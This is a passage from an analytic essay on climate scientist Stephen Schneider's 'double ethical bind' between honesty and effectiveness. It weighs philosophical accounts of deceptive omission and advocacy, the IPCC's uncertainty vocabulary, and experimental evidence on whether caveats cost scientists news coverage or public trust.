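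It does have support from before and after. The 1988 editorial already included the complaint that the public was hearing too few doubts. In 2010 Schneider appeared on the Australian program *Insight* in front of 52 self-described doubters. According to *Climate Scientist Stephen Schneider Versus The Sceptics* (2014), a case study of that broadcast, he criticized soundbite journalism there too and conceded that some climate scientists "overstate".

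In the part of the transcript that Curry reprints, a man in the audience said he had never heard a moderate scientist rebuke the doomsday talk. Schneider replied that it would be irresponsible to leave out either the better cases or the worst. He called the end of the world and "good for you" the two least probable outcomes. He said he worried more about the serious scenarios and wouldn't take "10% risks with planetary life support system", but he described this as a matter of personal values and said he always told people so. These remarks came late, but they agree with the editorial, which he wrote before the interview, so it can't have been an attempt to limit the damage from it.

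The most likely reading is that Schneider disliked what the media demanded, expected that scientists who wanted coverage, himself included, would partly give in to it, and hoped they could do so without becoming dishonest. How far they could go depends on what counts as dishonest. This reading is less flattering than Schneider's own and much less damning than his critics'.

### Four acts that people call dishonest

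The word can refer to at least four acts. Suppose a climate modeler thinks a farming region has a 10 percent chance of drying severely, a 60 percent chance of drying moderately and a 30 percent chance of changing very little. For each act, the table gives an invented statement and Schneider's closest wording.

| Act | What the modeler might say | Schneider in *Discover* |
|---|---|---|
| Asserting a falsehood | "The farms will dry out severely." | Scientists promise to tell "nothing but" the truth |
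| Omitting a doubt | "The farms could dry out severely", with no odds | "little mention of any doubts we might have" |
| Simplifying | "The region will probably get drier." | "simplified, dramatic statements" |
| Choosing what to stress | All three odds, then a long description of the severe case | "scary scenarios" |

Schneider admits to omitting, simplifying and choosing what to stress, but not to saying anything false. The simplified statement is true by the modeler's own estimate, which puts the chance of some kind of drying at 70 percent. Every account has to stress something, and a building inspector who spends most of his report on the blocked fire exit isn't deceiving anyone. Omission is harder to defend, and here the critics are right even when Schneider is quoted accurately. His own standard of honesty requires scientists to include all their doubts, so a scientist who makes little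 mention of them falls short of it.

The Cambridge philosopher Stephen John (2018) argues in *Scientific deceit* that when a scientist speaks to the public, there is little moral difference between lying and misleading by leaving something out. In ordinary conversation, a listener might share the blame for drawing a false conclusion from a true remark. But a member of the public usually lacks the training to notice what a scientist has left out, and may lack the means to challenge it.

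John calls this kind of deceit "wishful speaking." A scientist speaks wishfully when she makes a claim that her field's standards of evidence don't yet support, for the sake of the practical benefits of people believing it, whether or not it is true. In one of his examples, an epidemiologist tells radio listeners that a study found no side effects from a vaccine. The next day she reports a second study with the same result, and on the third day she says that no plausible mechanism for side effects is known. All of this is true, but she never mentions animal studies that did find side effects. Her listeners conclude that the vaccine is safe, which the evidence as a whole doesn't establish.

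Scientists can leave things out without deceiving anyone. John's test is whether the audience, given what it expects scientists to tell it, will take the silence to mean that a claim is well established when it isn't. An unknown researcher who never publishes a dull negative result misleads nobody, and neither would the modeler if she left out the name of her computer program. Leaving out the 10 percent is different, because many listeners would take "could dry out severely" as a forecast. When Schneider spoke of "any doubts we might have", he didn't separate the doubts that would change a listener's conclusion from those that wouldn't. A scientist who followed his sentence literally could therefore end up deceiving people without saying anything false, although another could follow it and drop only the trivial doubts.

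Neither good motives nor sincerity settles the matter. Klimazwiebel (2013), a climate blog, discusses a case from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who defended an atmospheric scientist for withholding information that she expected others to use misleadingly. The blogger thought this attitude was a problem in climate science and in the social sciences. On John's test, her expectation of misuse matters less than what the public would infer from her silence. John also imagines a climate scientist who sincerely believes that climate change is worse than feared, but whose evidence has not been peer reviewed. He argues that if the field's standards require peer review, she acts wrongly in asserting the claim as a scientist, even if it turns out to be true.

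Too many caveats can also do harm. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that experts' knowledge may have negative value if it creates unwarranted confidence, or if they express it so hesitantly that overstated claims push it aside. The article says experts owe decision-makers candid assessments of what they do and don't know. The modeler could meet that standard by giving her three odds in one sentence, which is much less than "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". Schneider got into trouble partly because he set a standard of honesty that nobody could meet on television and then admitted that scientists didn't meet it.

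### Is advocacy the opposite of honesty?

*The IPCC and finding the balance between science and advocacy* summarizes an essay that Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, wrote for Schneider's old journal, *Climatic Change*. He places scientists' public judgments on a continuum between science and advocacy. As a scientist moves toward advocacy, her worldview influences what she says more, and the risk to her professional standing tends to grow. Uncertainty also tends to grow, because she has to draw on additional models or ways of reaching decisions. "The planet has warmed" would be near the science end and "governments should tax coal" near the advocacy end, with a claim that the warming is dangerous somewhere between them. Donner quotes the IPCC's statement that deciding what counts as dangerous involves "both risk assessment and value judgments".

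This improves on Curry's sharp line between scientists who report findings and scientists who advocate, but it works less well as an account of honesty. Donner links being honest with the science end and being effective with the advocacy end, but how far a statement goes beyond the findings is a separate question from how candid the speaker is about it. On *Insight*, Schneider was an advocate and said so. Drug research, in contrast, can mislead without advocating anything. John cites a comparison of 96 studies of the drug sertraline, 55 of which its manufacturer, Pfizer, ultimately funded and controlled. All 55 reported positive results, while the other 41 were far more mixed. Industry-sponsored papers generally meet the standards of their field and urge no policy, so they would sit near the science end, but readers can still get a false idea of a drug if a company holds back its unfavorable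 results.

Donner says the only wrong position on the continuum is one that other people assign to a scientist or that she has "chosen without careful reflection". That is reasonable advice about whether to endorse a policy, but a scientist can reflect carefully and still decide to mislead people. Donner surely doesn't mean to allow that, but his rule needs a minimum standard of honesty at every point on the continuum.

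In *What should climate scientists advocate for?*, the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2015) argues that scientists' public statements in a politicized field are inevitably advocacy "for some position, view, or outcome", and that scientists should be explicit about the mix of values and science behind their views. The advice is good, and close to what Schneider wrote in 1988. But the claim that such statements are inevitably advocacy is true mainly because Schmidt defines advocacy so broadly. By his definition, a scientist who reports a temperature is an advocate, and the public still needs some way to distinguish her from a colleague who is asking for a tax.

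Climate scientists disagree about advocacy. Messling et al. (2025) interviewed 47 of them for *Advocacy defending science or destroying it*. Some feared that advocacy would compromise their impartiality and invite charges of bias, while others saw warning the public as a duty and a way to defend the credibility of science.

Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, instead divide the problem into five principles: honesty, precision, audience relevance, transparency about process, and specifying how uncertain the conclusions are. They hold that some of these matter in themselves and others only as means to an end, so communicators may trade them off against one another. This is the best answer to the objection about "balance". If honesty is among the principles that matter in themselves, as it surely should be, a scientist can give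 up some precision to be more useful to her audience without giving up any honesty. Schneider spoke only of being effective and being honest, so any concession to the audience sounded like a concession on honesty.

Their main example also shows that an omission can make a danger look smaller. The IPCC's fourth assessment gave incomplete projections of sea-level rise because scientists were uncertain how the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica might disintegrate. Keohane and his co-authors warn that some readers could have underestimated the risk. They want scientists to make such judgments on principle and not case by case, which is a fair criticism of Schneider's remark that "each of us has to decide". But Schneider was right that no formula can make these decisions. The principles still leave a lot to judgment, such as which uncertainty to specify when a scientist has only twenty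 seconds to speak.

### Why doubts seem to get in the way

Schneider assumed that stating doubts weakens a warning. Russill's criticism, which Curry quotes at length, offers a way to question that assumption. He asks whether the double ethical bind comes from the media, as Schneider thought, or from a failure to communicate the precautionary view that governments should act on a serious danger before the damage proves it real. When people think they should wait for proof, every doubt becomes a reason to wait, and a scientist will be tempted to hide hers. She could state them without undermining her case if the public accepted that a risk can justify action.

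Suppose a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening and would cost 100 units, and cutting emissions would prevent it at a cost of 2 units. The expected loss from doing nothing is 10 percent of 100, or 10 units, so the cuts are worth making even though the disaster probably won't happen. A scientist who says "there is a 10 percent chance" is stating both her doubt and her reason for acting. Schneider argued this way when he refused to take 10 percent risks with the planet.

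Russill goes further and suggests that Schneider's approach may hold back precautionary policy. First, if droughts and hot summers are what move the public, people are responding to damage they can already see, which is the habit that precaution is supposed to replace. Second, Schneider best explained the kinds of uncertainty that loaded dice illustrate, where the odds are known or enough throws will reveal them. Russill agrees that the dice show very well that things may turn out worse than expected as easily as better, so uncertainty alone is no argument for waiting. But many of the odds in climate science are subjective probabilities. If the public expects them to be as firm as the odds on dice, skeptics gain an advantage, because nobody can supply odds that firm in advance.

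Russill is persuasive about why the bind exists but less so about its effects. In the passages that Curry quotes, he raises the harm to precautionary policy mostly through questions, and he names no policy that Schneider's approach delayed. As Russill says, Schneider himself preferred precaution. Schneider also openly told people that some of his probabilities were subjective, which should have taught them not to expect odds as certain as those of dice. Even if the public favored precaution, scientists would still have little time to explain themselves on television. Russill also worries that Schneider gave experts too much say in matters that ordinary citizens should judge. This is close to Curry's complaint about elitism, although she and Russill want quite different policies.

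### The case against demanding openness

*Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, a companion paper by John, argues that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. This looks like a defense of what Schneider's critics accused him of.

In this argument, as the political theorist Alfred Moore summarizes it in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (2018), laypeople who learn from experts whose work they can't check make two assumptions without noticing. The first is that they should accept whatever meets scientific standards, and the second is that scientific institutions are working well enough for their claims to meet those standards. Climate skeptics mostly dispute the second. People judge the institutions by a naive idea of how science works, so seeing scientists at work can destroy trust that was well founded.

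John's example is Climategate. In one email that Moore reproduces, a scientist promised to keep two papers out of an IPCC report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is!" Phil Jones, who directed the research unit involved, later admitted that the emails "do not read well". Moore says that on closer inspection the emails showed nothing like corruption or fraud, and that most of the controversy came from outsiders misreading how scientists talk among themselves.

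John concludes from this that scientists may sometimes do better to "well-lead", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. This means bringing people to sound beliefs, even by hiding uncertainties or claiming more precision than the scientists have. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, describes John's example of a shepherd who sees one wolf and shouts that a pack is attacking. The townspeople come to believe, correctly, that the sheep are in danger, and they save the flock.

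Figdor, a philosopher and former news reporter, objects that this is wrong because, like the wishful speaking John condemns, it treats other people's beliefs as tools. John could reply that the shepherd's real message, that the sheep are in danger, is well supported. But he also holds that scientists are responsible for what they say as well as what they imply, so he can hardly use the true implication to excuse the false statement. In *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, Kelsall also rejects John's position, calling it epistemic paternalism, in which experts manage people's beliefs for their own good.

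Figdor also doubts John's explanation of why trust is fragile. She thinks people turn away from scientific institutions because cable television and the internet offer them plenty of alternatives, and that openness is one way for scientists to win them back. She also points out that a reporter can frame a story effectively while expressing exactly as much certainty as her sources do. Such framing stresses something without making it up. John's shepherd does make something up, but scientists can offer Schneider's scary scenarios without doing so.

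John is right that disclosure can mislead, and that a scientist's private sincerity is a poor test of her public claims. His case for allowing scientists to well-lead is much weaker, for practical reasons that Moore explains. Well-leading can't work if the audience knows about it, and it requires an audience that already trusts the speaker. Where people are already suspicious, as many are about climate, getting caught makes things worse. Moore adds that most people don't judge scientists on their own. They rely on journalists, elected representatives or campaign groups, who can put an embarrassing email into context only if they see it.

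Moore's point about secrecy is also relevant to Schneider's intentions in 1989. Someone with a plan to well-lead the public would have been foolish to announce it in a popular magazine. Schneider may have been careless, but he was more plausibly complaining about the practice, including his own part in it.

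## What did Schneider propose that scientists do about the bind?

Schneider complained that hostile critics who quoted him left out his solutions. This was a little unfair, because the *Discover* passage contains none. To find them, a critic would have had to look in his book *Global Warming* or the 1988 editorial. He had said that no formula would solve the bind, and he recommended something closer to a set of working habits.

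Schneider listed his proposals in his 1996 reply. He said scientists should find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. They should also write at several lengths, so that anyone who hears the short version can look up the long one. He wanted them to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a choice about values. When they give probabilities, they should say which are objective, which are subjective, and what the evidence is.

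### The climatic dice

The metaphor he used most was a game of chance. In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* he compared a region's summer to a roll of nature's "climatic dice", with perhaps 120 faces standing for wet, dry, warm and cold months, and so on. A long, reliable record of the region's weather gives the odds of each face, but those odds hold for the future only if the causes of past variation stay the same. He expected the greenhouse effect to replace some of the cold faces with warm ones. If some models were right about drying in the middle of continents, a few wet faces would turn dry as well.

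Schneider didn't say how many faces would change, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose the dice are one die with 120 equally likely faces, of which 40 are hot, 40 average and 40 cold. The chance of a hot summer is 40/120, or one in three. Replacing 20 cold faces with hot ones raises that chance to 60/120, or one in two, and lowers the chance of a cold summer from one in three to 20/120, or one in six.

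A single hot roll is weak evidence that a die is loaded. The original die comes up hot a third of the time, so a person who called a die loaded after any hot roll would mislabel a third of unaltered dice. If she started at even odds, a hot roll should raise her probability that the die is loaded only to 60 percent. A cold roll settles just as little, since the altered die still has 20 cold faces. It would help an audience to know this before the cold, wet summer that Schneider was worried about.

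More rolls make the two dice easier to tell apart, but slowly. In 100 independent rolls, the original die should come up hot about 33 times and the altered one about 50. An observer who calls the die loaded when she counts at least 42 hot rolls will be wrong less than one time in twenty, whichever die she has. No cut-off is nearly as accurate with ten rolls.

The rare faces make the problem urgent. Suppose 6 of the original hot faces stand for heat bad enough to ruin a harvest, and so do 6 of the 20 new ones. The yearly chance of a ruined harvest then doubles from 5 to 10 percent, and the chance of at least one in ten summers rises from 40 to 65 percent. A change in rare events also takes longer to detect. By the same standard of proof, an observer would need roughly 300 rolls to tell 5 percent from 10, so a farmer could live with double the risk for the rest of his life without being able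 to prove it from his own harvests. Schneider concluded that waiting for more data has its own risk, because people would then have to adapt to a much larger change in climate.

I think this is the best of his remedies, although it has faults. Russill's objection, that dice suggest firmer odds than climate science can supply, still stands. The metaphor also leaves out the main reason for expecting warming. Counting rolls can show that a die has changed but not what changed it, and a slow natural cycle in the ocean might shift the odds for a while. Climate scientists knew that carbon dioxide traps heat and that people were adding it to the air, so they had good reason to expect warming before it appeared in the temperature record.

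### A ladder of writings

Schneider called his second remedy a hierarchy of written products, from editorials through articles to books. The 1996 reply is a small example. It is about a page long and refers readers to an 18-page journal article and two books, the older from 1976.

A ladder like this allows an author to be honest with anyone who checks, but does very little for people who don't. If a television spot reached 50 million people and one viewer in a thousand went on to read the book, which is surely generous, only 50,000 people would learn the caveats. Under John's test, what matters is what an audience will conclude from what it hears, so a caveat in the book can't repair a false impression left by the broadcast.

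The history of the *Discover* passage is also discouraging. Neither the earlier editorial nor Schneider's published correction stopped the cut versions from circulating. The ladder did give his defenders something to cite, but it works better as evidence in a later dispute than as a substitute for a doubt that was left out.

The proposal also works only if the short version is no stronger than the long one. If a scientist says "will" on television and "might" in her book, the book doesn't excuse the broadcast, because it shows she knew the claim was uncertain.

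### Odds and values

Schneider kept using the same questions to separate science from policy. The home page of his website, Stanford University's *Understanding and Solving the Climate Change Problem*, still directs visitors to a section on the scientific questions of what can happen, what the odds are and how anyone knows. Stanford News Service's *Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy* describes a 2001 seminar where he listed policy questions: how much damage people are willing to risk, what they would pay to lower the risk, who should pay, and how to spend money that could otherwise go to housing or schools.

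The die example shows why the distinction is useful. Two residents of the farming region may both accept that the yearly chance of a ruined harvest has doubled to 10 percent. One wants to spend public money to stop the chance rising further, and the other would rather spend it on a hospital. More rolls of the die wouldn't settle their disagreement, and a climate scientist has no special authority to settle it either. She may still take a side. Schneider's site quotes him as saying that scientists shouldn't "hang up our citizenship at the door of a public meeting", and he thought they could speak as citizens as long as they made clear when they were doing so.

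At the same seminar he gave three rules for a responsible scientific advocate. She must first become conscious of her own values, which he thought required constant criticism from colleagues because people can't fix biases they don't see. She must then present her information explicitly, with numbers and relative probabilities, and label speculation as speculation. Finally, she must not hype or use fear as a tool, even though he said people may be more likely to act when they are scared. Like his other late remarks, this last rule is not conclusive evidence of what he meant in 1989.

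Odds and values are harder to separate than Schneider's questions suggest, because somebody has to decide which outcomes to give odds for. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tell authors that they can frame a finding to avoid false alarms or to avoid missed dangers, and that the choice affects which information they emphasize. A scientist who gives only the odds of a ruined harvest influences what her audience worries about, even if she doesn't tell them what to do.

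### Objective and subjective odds

The original die in the example has objective odds in Schneider's sense, but most of what the public wants to know about climate requires subjective odds. As he told the seminar in 2001, there could be "no objective data on 2100 for 99 years".

Listeners may take the word "subjective" to mean "made up". The IPCC's *Working Group II* volume of the third report, which covers the impacts of climate change, lists legitimate reasons why experts have to use judgment. Data may be missing or biased, researchers may know that a process matters without knowing its mathematical form, and nobody can predict how people will behave. Schneider's request for the basis of each probability matters at least as much as his request for a label, because listeners learn more from "my estimate, from models and past climates" than from "subjective".

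### From the dice to the IPCC's vocabulary

In 2000 Schneider and Richard Moss tried to make these habits common practice among those writing the IPCC's third report. *Reducing Doubt About Uncertainty* (2011), a summary from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, quotes the questions they began with. They asked how science could be useful when evidence was incomplete and experts' subjective judgments differed, and how scientists could keep slight disagreements from looking like pure speculation.

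Their guidance had two main parts. The first was a fixed vocabulary in which each term stood for a range of probabilities, so that scientists could express uncertainty without a long caveat. In the third report, "likely" meant 66 to 90 percent and "very likely" meant 90 to 99. The second was a traceable account, a written explanation of how the authors had weighed the evidence behind each major finding, for readers who wanted more detail than a short statement could give.

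The IPCC revised the guidance for lead authors for its fourth report (IPCC 2005) and again in 2010. The 2010 version has two scales. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Likelihood is a probability, with seven standard terms from "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1 percent) to "virtually certain" (99 to 100 percent). "Likely" now means 66 to 100 percent, so it overlaps with "very likely", which means 90 to 100 percent.

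Some of the advice from Mastrandrea and colleagues bears directly on the bind. They encourage authors to report unlikely outcomes with severe consequences and to give their probabilities where possible, which is close to offering a scary scenario along with its odds. They suggest stating both the chance that something will happen and the chance that it won't, since a 10 percent chance of dying sounds worse than a 90 percent chance of surviving. They also let authors state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming, which sensibly relaxes the duty to include every doubt. And because groups tend to become overconfident as they talk, they suggest that members write down their own estimates before discussing them.

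Schneider's fourth remedy is partly lost, however, because the same word is used whether a likelihood comes from statistics, models or asking experts. Readers have to find the traceable account to learn whether a given "likely" is objective or subjective.

The 2010 note stayed in use after the report it was meant for, and the IPCC's sixth report, completed in 2023, used the same likelihood scale. In 2021 *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* still treated the note as the current guidance, and called for a new one that would make "more likely than not" a routine option, partly because courts use that standard. It also suggests reading "medium confidence" as broadly equivalent to "more likely than not", although under the 2010 note confidence should not be read as a probability at all. If specialists find it natural to mix the two scales, other readers probably will too.

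### How readers take the words

A fixed vocabulary helps only if readers understand it roughly as the authors do. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009) with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60 percent of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and, for each sentence, gave their best estimate of the probability the authors intended and the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant.

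The researchers compared four groups. One saw only the words, and a second could click a button at any time to see the IPCC's table of meanings. The other two saw a numerical range beside each term, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one. The table below shows the share of people in the first two groups whose entire range of values fell inside the IPCC's.

| Term | Official meaning | Words only (65 people) | Table available (67 people) |
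|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 8% | 16% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% | 40% | 42% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 5% | 8% |

This test is strict, since someone who takes "very likely" to mean 85 to 95 percent fails it despite understanding the sentence well enough for most purposes. But nearly a third of the words-only group put even their highest value for "very likely" below 90 percent, and about half of each group put even their lowest value for "very unlikely" above 10 percent.

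Some of the sentences were also awkward. To get enough examples of "unlikely", the researchers reversed four sentences, producing, for example, a statement that it was very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent. These double negatives may have confused people, but they can't explain everything, because the researchers found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same term, and one of the "very unlikely" sentences was plainly worded. All three "unlikely" sentences had been reversed, so the researchers couldn't compare them with a plain sentence using that term.

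Readers' errors ran toward the middle of the scale. They took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the authors intended, and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. A scientist who carefully uses the official words may therefore understate the likelihood of her main finding and overstate that of a remote catastrophe, while believing she has been accurate about both.

A much larger study found the same pattern. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) summarizes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences and were randomly assigned to see either the IPCC's table alongside them or the numbers in the sentences themselves, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, people read the statements as closer to 50 percent than the authors intended. Putting the numbers in the sentences brought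 people's readings closer to the official meanings, helped them tell the terms apart, and made interpretations more similar across languages.

It is not surprising that the table does less good, since Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) observe in *Verbal probabilities* that readers often ignore such guidelines. The European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA) *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that researchers agree in criticizing the use of likelihood words alone. Institutions also define these words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares their scales, in which "likely" means 66 to 100 percent for the IPCC, 66 to 90 for EFSA and 60 to 90 for NATO.

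Budescu also wants the IPCC to change the ranges. He and his colleagues asked people what the terms meant in daily use, derived new cut-offs from the American answers, and tested them on the British and Australian ones. About 40 percent of estimates matched the new ranges, against 26 percent for the IPCC's. Part of that gain may come from widening the IPCC's narrow ranges for the two extreme terms, since any wider range will include more answers but be less informative. His proposal that authors always print a number beside the word avoids this problem, and the evidence for it is stronger.

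IPCC authors disagreed about whether to act on the large study when it appeared. Verma, Howgego and Padma (2014) quote Shreekant Gupta, who thought the panel "would do well to consider the study carefully", and N. H. Ravindranath, who saw no reason for change. Ravindranath said that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the current terms and that none had seriously objected. But people who misread "very likely" don't know they have misread it, so they would have no reason to object.

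### When only one sentence goes out

Schneider's remedies were supposed to work under the conditions that created the bind, so the hard case is a broadcast that uses only one sentence. The ladder fails here because listeners won't read the books. The broadcast can still include the IPCC's probability terms, but listeners don't have the table that defines them and will probably interpret them as closer to 50 percent than intended.

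The dice metaphor works better because "No single summer proves it, but we're loading the dice" takes about four seconds to say and conveys both the doubt and the warning. But an editor can cut half of it, much as critics cut the *Discover* passage.

Uncertainty is harder to edit out when it is stated as a number. The modeler who gave a farming region a 10 percent chance of severe drying and a 60 percent chance of moderate drying could say, "I'd put the chance of severe drying at one in ten, and of some drying at seven in ten." At 50 words in twenty seconds, that takes about eight seconds. "I'd put" marks the odds as her own judgment, and she has said nothing about policy. If an editor removes the second half, the first half is still true and still includes the uncertainty. She has to leave out the basis for her estimate, and she has no room to explain her values unless she drops something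 else, so she follows the last two remedies only in part.

A producer can still pass over the scientist's sentence for a guest who promises ruin or promises that nothing will happen. Schneider knew this, and he wanted the media and congressional hearings to change as well. He proposed a doctrine of "perspective", under which they would give each claim attention according to its assessed likelihood instead of giving equal time to opposite extremes. But editors and politicians would have to adopt that remedy, and a scientist with twenty seconds on the air could not apply it herself.

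## Does admitting doubt cost a scientist attention or trust?

The double ethical bind rests on assumptions about how journalists and audiences respond to doubt. If journalists ran hedged stories as readily as bold ones, and audiences trusted scientists no less for admitting doubt, scientists could be candid without hurting their cause much. Schneider judged mostly from his own dealings with reporters. Researchers have since tested these assumptions with press releases and survey experiments, and have also asked whether scientists lose credibility when they urge a policy. They have mostly found less harm than scientists fear, although the evidence on news coverage is weaker than it first appears.

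### Do caveats cost coverage?

Much of the evidence on coverage comes from health research, where universities and journals issue press releases and journalists turn some of them into stories. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the research papers behind them and 668 news stories. They called a release exaggerated if it went beyond the paper, for instance by saying that a food causes a disease when the paper reported only that the two tend to occur together. Depending on the type of claim, a third or more of the releases were exaggerated. News stories often repeated the exaggerations, but exaggerated releases were no more likely than others to get coverage.

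*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 press releases from journals such as *Nature* and the *Lancet*. Releases with exaggerated health advice led to news 34 percent of the time, against 53 percent for the others. Releases with exaggerated causal claims seemed to do better, at 66 percent against 49 percent, but there were only 35 of them. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, ran from a 1-point loss to a 35-point gain. The study doesn't show that exaggeration increases news coverage, but it hardly rules this out for causal claims.

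Because caveats are rare, the researchers combined the two collections to study them. Releases that qualified a causal claim got coverage 63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for those that didn't. Among releases that gave health advice, 48 percent of those with a caveat got coverage, compared with 56 percent of those without. But only 29 advice releases had a caveat, and the true difference could be anything from a 28-point loss to a 12-point gain. Releases with caveats may differ from the rest in other ways, such as the importance of the research, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the caveat.

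Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, used a randomized trial to try to isolate the effect of admitting doubt. Nine British press offices sent them 312 health-related releases before issuing them, and the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For one group, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" instead of "increases" for a study that had found only a correlation. For another, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group received both suggestions, and the control group received a trivial one, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any of the changes.

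Coverage was 55 percent both with and without the suggested wording. It was 53 percent with the suggestion to add a sentence and 56 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adams and her colleagues detected no loss of coverage from caution, but warned that the randomized comparison could have missed one, because many press offices were already writing cautiously and others turned the suggestions down.

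Those nearly equal percentages understate any effect of the extra sentence, because the two sets of groups didn't differ enough in how often they used it. The researchers estimate that 40 percent of releases in the groups offered the sentence included one, against 17 percent of the rest, a gap of 23 points. If the sentence cut a release's chance of coverage by 10 points, coverage in the two sets of groups would differ by only about 2 points, which a trial of this size could not detect. By the same calculation, the observed 3-point difference would mean a loss of 13 points per sentence. That estimate is very rough and may reflect only chance, but the trial can't exclude a penalty of that size.

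Adams and colleagues also compared releases by their final text, ignoring the random groups. Releases with the sentence did better, at 66 percent compared with 52 percent. But the press offices had chosen which sentences to keep, so this comparison has the same weakness as the earlier studies. Nobody in this line of research has found a general penalty for caveats, though a moderate one could still exist.

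News stories often left out the caveats. In the trial, 20 percent of stories commented on whether the evidence could show cause and effect when the press release had done so, and almost none did otherwise. Sumner and colleagues studied a wider range of caveats and found them in a little under half of the stories whose press releases had included one. So a scientist may be able to state a doubt without losing news coverage, but she can't count on the public hearing about it.

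Schneider's problem was also harder than a health press officer's. The exaggerations in these studies were mostly small changes of wording, such as "boosts" for "might increase", and none of the researchers tested a scary scenario. They studied how journalists used written releases, which have far more room for a caveat than a twenty-second television spot.

### Does stated uncertainty cost trust?

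Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with a total of 4,249 people, and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. Some saw only the estimate, others also saw a numerical range, and the rest read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

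In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated this comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They used the estimate that about 17 percent (range 10 to 34 percent) of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. In a second study, 2,309 people in Britain read about average daily deaths, either over the past week or as forecast for the coming week. The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

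| Experiment | Trust in | Estimate alone | With a range | With a vague statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | The number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| | The report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | The number | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
| | The people who produced it | 4.67 | 4.61 | 4.55 |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | The number | 4.12 | 4.23 | 3.76 |

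Across four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague statement lowered it by 0.55. If the answers follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw a range trusted the number about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of those who were shown no uncertainty. For the vague statement, it was the 29th percentile. Trust in the people behind the number fell by a negligible 0.03 standard deviations with a range and by 0.21 with the vague statement.

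The results held up on a contested subject. In the fourth experiment, on migration to Britain, people with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less than others, but stated uncertainty affected both groups similarly. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers of a real story saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent. Some versions called this an estimate or added a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent. Neither addition reduced readers' trust in the figure or the statisticians. However, these readers had volunteered for the survey and already trusted the statisticians a good deal.

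Schneider's subject was the future, so the forecast in the British COVID-19 study is especially relevant. Kerr and colleagues found the same pattern for the forecast as for the past week's deaths. A range did not detectably reduce trust, and the vague statement reduced trust in the number but not in the people who produced it. But a forecast for next week is much easier to trust than one for 2100, and the researchers cite another COVID-19 study in which people who saw a range for future deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

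Ranges may do little harm to trust partly because people don't absorb much of the doubt, which also means that the ranges don't inform them well. In the online experiments, a range increased the uncertainty that people perceived only about half as much as the vague statement did. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, perceived uncertainty did not detectably change. In the British COVID-19 study, seeing a range did not make people think the number was more uncertain.

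Someone who had assumed that an unemployment figure was exact has good reason to trust it less after learning how wide the range is, as van der Bles and colleagues point out. Trust in the speaker matters more for the double ethical bind, because a scientist who loses it will find it harder to warn people about anything else. Giving numerical ranges did not detectably reduce that trust in any of these experiments, which lends some support to Schneider's advice to give odds.

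### The sea-level experiment

Howe and colleagues (2019) found that stating a doubt can even increase trust. Howe's *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* explains that research on persuasion had not led her to expect this, because it usually finds that confident speakers persuade people best. But she also knew that people who hear a forecast of 67 °F expect the real temperature to be near that, not exactly that. She and her colleagues thought that people might make a similar allowance for climate forecasts, and might think better of a scientist who openly acknowledged the uncertainty.

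Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) describes an experiment that tested how admitting doubt affects trust, using a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Some people read that scientists expected the sea to rise about 4 feet in the next 100 years. Others also read that it could rise as little as 1 foot or as much as 7, and the share reporting high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher in that group. Giving people the worst case without the best case produced no such gain.

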